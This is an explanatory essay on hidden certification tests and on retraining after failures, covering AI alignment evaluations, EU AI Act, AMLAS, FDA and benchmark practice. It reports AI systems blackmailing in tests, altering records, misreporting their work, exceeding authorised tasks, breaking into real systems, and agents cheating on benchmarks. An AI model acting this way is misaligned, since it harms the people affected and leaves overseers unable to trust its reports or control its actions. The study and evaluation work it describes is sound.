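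Training on responses that resisted misbehaving in dilemmas similar to the test's lowered the failure rate only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

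The team got a better result from data that looked quite different, conversations in which the user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice. This training used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas and lowered the failure rate on the original tests by the same amount. The model also did better in an automated alignment assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the failure rate was 19%.

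Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. The experiments are also limited, because the team compared many versions of the training data on the original tests. This made those tests development data, so the separate audits are the better guide.

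*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of cases. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar dilemmas, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations. Later models had not trained on them, but they may have read about the test, which Anthropic had published. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models that had finished their general training on text before the test was published, so the models could not know the scenario.

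Despite the perfect scores, Anthropic found more such failures when it later explored other simulated workplaces. Leading models altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

Training on material less similar to the test cases does not always generalize either. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared training on "aligned" and "misaligned" documents, with less encouraging results. The choice of documents affected behaviour in situations close to the training material. In ordinary chats, both kinds of document improved alignment by about the same amount, and in tasks where the model acted on its own, neither had an effect. A developer who avoids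 training on the test cases therefore still has to check whether the repair works elsewhere.

### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

A model can also pass an alignment test because the test leaves out the conditions under which the model misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on programs with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had shown that such training can make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

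Researchers tried to repair a fault in the language model GPT-4o by training it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They then asked it eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. They repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the faulty training data.

After 10,000 examples, the model gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of the standard questions and 0.41% of those with the programming instruction. Dubiński and colleagues describe this difference as tenfold, although the two averages differ by a factor of about four. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with that instruction. Most of the remaining misaligned answers were to two of the eight questions. A certifier who collected 200 answers with the programming instruction would have about a 44%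 chance of seeing no misaligned answer, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The effect was much larger when the team mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20% flawed programs in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the programming instruction. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were flawed programs. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to one bored on a road trip.

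The 10,000 good examples were general conversations, not corrected answers to the test questions, so this study doesn't show what training on the test's own failures would do. The problem here was that the test had no questions of the kind that triggered the misbehaviour. The low score was accurate for the standard questions, and the developer could have achieved it without ever seeing them, so keeping the test secret would not have helped.

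A certifier can reduce this risk by asking what data the model was trained on and adding prompts that resemble any doubtful material. A random sample from real use would also include programming requests at their usual rate, but could easily miss a rarer trigger. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and artificial, but they think the repairs may be worthwhile because they reduced misbehaviour both with and without the trigger.

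### Held-out tests for automated alignment research

Developers are beginning to use AI agents to repair alignment failures, and these agents can try far more methods than a human team. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how to keep some tests away from such agents. Two of its three authors are Anthropic researchers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten kinds of failure in small language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information.

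For each failure, the tests had different roles:

- The agents tried to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the names of these benchmarks and received the scores, but never saw a test question.
- Nobody told the agents about a further benchmark, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods.
- Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, provided the final test. The researchers chose nothing on the basis of its results.

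For each benchmark, they measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined these shares using the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark got a total score of zero, however well it did on the others.

The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods selected for the final test reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the Petri audits. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, which strongly supports using several. An agent can overfit a benchmark by using its scores, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they claim that the agents couldn't overfit because they never saw the questions.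 They also acknowledge that picking the best of about 150 methods inflates the result, so the hidden benchmark and Petri are better evidence than the benchmarks the agents optimised.

The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In others, the agent copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

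In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This time the agent optimised the Petri score directly, while the researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test. After about 60 hours, the agent had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the main study because Petri was no longer an independent test. In its summary, Anthropic adds that some failures may be so rare or new that no benchmark for them exists, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

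*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more pessimistic about handing this research to AI agents. Even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it, their work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, so developers may trust a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by working on failures that existing tests can measure. Their results don't show that agents could safely do research whose success is hard to judge.

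### Failed and missing tests in 2026

OpenAI faced the choice between repairing and discarding a model in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, whose names are not public.

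OpenAI gave up the release, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company will look for the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that it plans further reinforcement learning (training by reward) for future versions of GPT-6. This plan falls between the two options in the 2025 example. If the fault came from the last stage of training, going back to the underlying model could remove its cause. If the underlying model has the fault too, or if OpenAI rewards the next version for passing the same two evaluations, a better score on them would be weak evidence that the fault was fixed.

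A developer may also discover a failure that no test covered. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. Anthropic said its auditing before release "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present. The company had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

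Anthropic then added such exercises to its tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5, the model it was most concerned about, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Anthropic also built a held-out evaluation for one cause of the incidents, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. More alignment training reduced the tendency there, which is better evidence of a repair than passing a reconstruction of the incidents would be.

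Developers publish many of their alignment results in system cards, documents that describe a model and its testing before release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. To know how much weight to give such a finding, readers need to know whether the developer trained the model on the tests or on similar situations. For the blackmail test and related tests, Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released Anthropic models that were trained on the artificial dilemmas.

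## Who may see certification data and failure reports

The value of a test result depends on what the developer knew about the test while building the system. Before the first submission, the certifier should write an access policy that sets out who may see the certification data, the individual results and the failure report, and when. The policy should be written this early because a developer who fails a test has a strong incentive to ask for more detail, and a certifier who wants to keep a paying customer may be tempted to give it.

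### What an access policy has to settle

Suppose the certifier tests pedestrian detectors from several companies each year. It has collected 1,000 cases and sealed them in five sets of 200. Its policy might look like this:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who holds the sets? | Two assessors who do no development work |
| Where does the test run? | On the certifier's computer, with no network connection |
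| Who sees individual results? | The two assessors and, in a dispute, an independent reviewer |
| What may the failure report contain? | The decision, failure categories in coarse bands, and any serious hazard |
| How many attempts may a developer make? | Five a year, each on a different set |
| What does the certifier log? | Every submission, every access to a set and every message to a developer |
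| When does the certifier retire a set? | At the end of the year, or at once if it leaks |

With five attempts and a total risk of 5%, the certifier tests each attempt at the 1% level, which puts the pass mark at 190 out of 200.

A gap in one rule can make the others ineffective. Limiting the failure report to a few categories achieves little if the test runs on the developer's server, where a program could save every image. Running the test on the certifier's computer keeps the images secret, but the developer must then hand over a valuable program that the certifier could copy or lose.

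### One failed certification from submission to retest

Under this policy, a failed certification could go as follows:

1. In March, the developer submits a finished detector and declares any earlier attempts with other certifiers. The certifier records the detector's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. This makes it possible to check later that the cars on sale contain the detector that took the test.
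2. The assessors run the detector on the first set. It gets 176 cases right and fails.
3. A colleague who hasn't seen the detector's answers marks all 200 images again, in case some of the failures are the certifier's own mistakes. They are not.
4. The certifier sends the failure report, which names low sun and partly hidden people and warns that the detector may miss people lying on the road.
5. One of the developer's engineers calls to ask whether the low-sun failures came from a single crossing. The assessor declines to answer and logs the question.
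6. The developer collects new images, stages scenes with dummies and retrains the detector.
7. In June, the developer resubmits. The assessors record the new hash and run the detector on the second set. It gets 192 cases right and passes.
8. In December, the certifier retires the first set and releases all 200 images.

The developer has to wait until December for the images because the other companies take their first test on the same set. If cars with the fault were already on the road, the certifier would release the image of the fallen pedestrian in March and stop using that set.

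The phone call in step 5 is the hardest part to control, because the assessor may want to help. An answer would be an informal leak, and the engineer might pass it on to companies that have not yet been tested on the same set.

### Independence and logging in AMLAS

AMLAS requires independent verification and a log of how the team kept the verification data from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues address the degree of independence only in an explanatory note, which ties it to the criticality of the model. Independence can vary with, for example, whether the data come from one hospital or several. Errors in a pedestrian detector can kill, so it would seem to need verification engineers from a separate organisation.

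The log also records which tests the team ran and why, and it serves as evidence in the safety case that verification was independent. A regulator who finds a gap in the log can therefore challenge the test result without showing that anything leaked. However, even a complete log doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because it can show who opened a file but not what they told others about it.

The engineers who build a model into a larger system also need to hear about its failures. Under AMLAS, they must predict the model's errors, partly from the verification findings, so that the system can tolerate them. For instance, a car might ignore a gap of a few frames in the detection of someone who was visible a moment earlier. These engineers need to know that the detector performs poorly in low sun, but they don't need the 12 images. They often work for the same company as the developers, so the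 certifier should assume that the developers will learn whatever it tells the engineers.

AMLAS's verification stage has no rule on whether testers can reuse the same data after a model fails and developers retrain it. It allows testers to add data after an unclear result. In one example, a network that predicts stopping distances is safe everywhere in the tested range except at three points, and testers may need more data around those points to find the exact conditions in which it is unsafe. Such data help to map a fault but, like the results of any deliberate search, don't show how often it occurs.

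### Annex VII of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with access in the other direction, from the assessor to the developer's data. For some high-risk systems, an outside assessor called a notified body decides on the certificate. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Act, lists this assessor's powers:

- It gets full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data where its task requires this, if appropriate through a remote connection.
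- It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

The procedure therefore starts from tests that the provider ran on its own data. A notified body that relies on these tests has to find out who in the company saw the test cases, and a log like the one in AMLAS would help. Otherwise, the notified body needs its own data. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members will in some cases need independent, well-documented data sets for additional testing.

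If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. Reporting only "failed" would hardly satisfy this rule, but a report by failure category might, since the annex doesn't define how detailed the reasons must be. If the training data is at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with it, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

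Annex VII does not address the reuse of test data after a refusal or limit the number of applications. A notified body could list the failed cases in its reasons, let the provider retrain on them and run the same test again. The only obstacle is the general requirement that tests be adequate, and an assessor who understands the problem would conclude that repeating the same test is not adequate.

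The Act makes repeated attempts harder to hide. A provider has to declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. Article 45 also requires each notified body to tell the others which certificates it has refused, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Certifiers can use this information to count a developer's earlier failures when they set the pass mark, though the article doesn't require them to. A provider who withdraws an application shortly before the decision may keep that attempt out of the count, because there is no refusal to report.

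The July 2026 amendment left the wording of Annex VII unchanged but postponed the requirements that assessors will check. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

Notified bodies will never assess many of these systems. For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system. Biometric systems need an outside assessor only if the provider has not fully applied recognised standards or specifications. Medical devices follow their own certification law, to which the Act adds Annex VII's rules on data access and retraining. The pedestrian detector falls outside Annex VII because cars are among the products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Commission must take the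 Act's requirements into account when it adopts rules for vehicles.

When a provider checks its own system, it also sets the access policy. The certifier and the developer share an employer and a launch date, so keeping them separate matters more than it would with an outside assessor.

### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation is on the same list as cars. According to the European Union's official text of the amendment, aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account without interfering with the sector's existing conformity assessment system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore writing its own rules. It published guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in March 2024. In notice 2025-07, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal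 would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report by outside contractors that doesn't bind the agency, explains the development process behind the guidance. The process includes independent verification of the data and the learning. That step determines who checks the work, but an applicant whose model fails still needs a rule on whether the new version can be tested on the same data.

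The contractors also recommend using the trained model's behaviour to improve the data sets, for example by correcting biases it reveals. This is ordinary development for training data. If engineers adjusted the test data in the same way, the test would depend on the model it is meant to evaluate, so the policy has to exclude the certification set from this process.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses reuse more directly in its guidance on computer-assisted detection, software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays and scans. Since 2012, it has advised manufacturers who reuse test cases to draw them at random from a larger collection that grows over time, put a small fixed limit on how often they use each case, and log every access. Only the assessment team should see the cases, and developers should receive only summary results. This advice covers any reuse, including a second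 attempt after a failure. It isn't binding, and the manufacturers hold the data themselves.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, describing how it intends to modify an AI-enabled device and how it will test each new version. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Such plans reduce paperwork, but under them a company may test many versions with no outside assessor present. The plan should therefore specify how often the company may use each test case and who may see the results.

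### What benchmark keepers hide

Organisations that run public benchmarks have more practice than most regulators at keeping tests secret from people who want to beat them. ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, divides its evaluation tasks into three groups according to where the test runs. Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private tasks are sent over the internet to commercial models, whose operators could record them. For the private tasks, competitors submit their programs, which run without internet access, and see their scores but not the tasks.

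A certifier could adopt the same distinction. Once a set has passed through a developer's server, the certifier can no longer vouch for its secrecy and should give less weight to later results on it, even though the set may not be compromised. Repeated scores created a risk of overfitting even with the private tasks.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how language models respond to dangerous requests. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps others hidden for official tests. Developers learn which of five grades their model received, overall and in each of 12 hazard categories. The category grades allow about 244 million different reports, or 28 bits of information, compared with 9.5 bits for the pedestrian report, which has six categories and three bands. A certifier with many thousands of cases could send a report this detailed and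 still reuse the set for at least a few attempts, but a certifier with only 200 cases could not.

Developers can ignore a leaderboard they consider unfair, but failing a certification test may prevent them from selling their product. The secrecy that leaderboard competitors tolerate may therefore be unacceptable in certification unless developers can appeal.

### Secure computation

Developers often refuse to share a model because it is valuable, and certifiers refuse to share the test because it would lose its value once disclosed. Secure multi-party computation keeps both secret during testing by splitting every number into random-looking parts.

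Suppose one pixel of a test image has the value 120 and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. The certifier picks two random numbers, 417 and 862, then chooses a third, 841, so that the three add up to 2,120, which ends in 120. It sends one number to each of three servers. No server can infer the pixel from its own number. The developer splits the model's parameters in the same way.

The servers can add two hidden numbers by adding their parts. If a second value of 35 is split into 590, 208 and 237, the servers get 7, 70 and 78, which add up to 155. Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange disguised intermediate results. Any computer calculation can be built from additions and multiplications, so the servers can run the whole model and compare its answers with the correct ones. They then combine their parts of a single number, the score.

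Buchsbaum and colleagues recommend using protocols that remain secure even if a participant breaks the rules, where practical. The protocol in their trial tolerates one corrupt server out of three. Communication between the servers took 13.5 of the protocol's 15.4 seconds, and each server handled about 125 megabytes of traffic. A pedestrian detector is so much larger than the model in that trial that a contract and a locked room at the certifier's office are still more practical.

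Another reason Buchsbaum and colleagues give for hiding the model from the certifier is that, in their setting, the tester may be a customer who pays less if the model scores badly. If that customer could examine the model, they could pick the cases it gets wrong. Secure computation prevents this, but it doesn't stop the customer from writing a test that is too hard for every model. Buchsbaum and colleagues leave that problem to later research.

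Secure computation does not hide the score, and the score reveals something about the test. Suppose 60 of the 200 images show an empty crossing. A developer who submits a program that never marks anyone will score exactly 60 and learn how many crossings are empty. If the developer then submits a normal detector altered to ignore everyone in dark images, the drop from the normal detector's score indicates how many night scenes contain people. Several companies can pool such results. Secure computation also prevents the certifier from inspecting the programs and recognising them as probes, so the certifier still needs to limit attempts and feedback.

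If the servers reveal only the total, nobody learns which cases the detector failed. The certifier can still get a report by category if it sorts the images beforehand and has the servers add up the failures in each group. But no assessor can compare an image counted as a failure with the detector's answer and notice that the detector was right.

### Contesting a hidden test

Certifiers also make mistakes, and may overlook a person in the shadows or label a mannequin in a shop window as a pedestrian. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, and the detector fails a case whenever its correct answer contradicts the label. With a pass mark of 188, these errors lower the chance of passing from about 58% to about 20% for a detector with a true pass rate of 94%.

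Developers can't find such errors without seeing the images. Training on the failed cases wouldn't reveal the errors either, because a developer who trusts the labels will train the detector to classify mannequins as people. In the experiment with regular expressions, a language model similarly learned to reject "hotdog" because the reference answer rejected it.

Secrecy also makes the requirement harder to define. As Buchsbaum and colleagues point out, neither a contract nor a regulation can specify a test that has to stay hidden. The certifier can still publish its marking instructions, with example images that are not in any set. The instructions can state, for example, whether a cyclist counts as a pedestrian, or whether a person does when only their legs are visible behind a van. Developers can argue about these rules before the test, when nobody knows whom they will favour.

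Article 44 of the AI Act requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies. For a hidden test, the appeal could go to an independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement and may see the images, the marking and the detector's answers. The reviewer would report only the corrected score and whether the decision changes. The developer learns a little from this, so the certifier must include the possible appeal outcomes when it counts the possible reports.

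The reviewer should check the passes as well as the failures. Suppose the assessors wrongly failed the detector on four images and wrongly passed it on four others. Correcting only the failures would raise its score from 176 to 180, although the correct score is still 176. Checking a sample of the passes might not be enough, because a random sample of 24 would miss all four errors more than half the time. For a set of 200 images, the simplest method is to have someone who doesn't know the detector's answers mark every image again, as in the March test.

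In some disputes, the developer will insist on seeing the image, and a court may agree. The certifier can then disclose the disputed cases and stop using that set. This is another reason to keep spare sets ready, since a certifier with only one set will resist every appeal.

Outsiders such as road-safety groups can't check a hidden test either, so they have to take the certifier's word that the 200 cases represent real traffic and are not unusually easy. A published statistic would not be enough to show this. *Machine Learning Application Approval* reports that, of many methods tried for measuring whether a data set is complete and representative, none was sufficient without careful analysis by experts. An outside auditor would therefore have to inspect the images in confidence.

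Everyone else can check the test after the certifier retires the set. If the certifier publishes the set's hash before the first test and releases the images once the set is retired, anyone can confirm that these are the images it used. Outsiders can then look for wrong markings, missing conditions or suspiciously easy scenes. These checks come too late to stop a bad certificate, but a certifier has reason to be careful if it knows that others will inspect its work.

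Data protection may prevent such a release. Images of crossings show faces and number plates, and blurring them would alter the test. Under the amended AI Act, a provider may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. No other party may have access to these data, and the provider must delete them once it has corrected the bias. A test set that contains data collected under this exception therefore can't be published when it is retired.

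Hiding the test from developers also gives the certifier a lot of power, because it alone knows the cases. A corrupt employee could sell them. The Act lets a provider choose its notified body, so an assessor known for generous failure reports might attract more customers. Publishing the hash protects developers against a certifier that swaps in harder cases after seeing their model, but it doesn't protect the public against a leak.

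Sealed sets can help to detect a leak. In June, the certifier still has three unopened sets, with 600 cases in total. It can ask a separate organisation to hold them and run every successful detector on them, without telling the developer the results. If a detector gets 198 of 200 cases right on the test (99%) but only 540 of the 600 sealed ones (90%), chance alone would produce such a gap only about once in 50,000 tests. The certifier would then have good grounds to suspend the certificate and read the access log.
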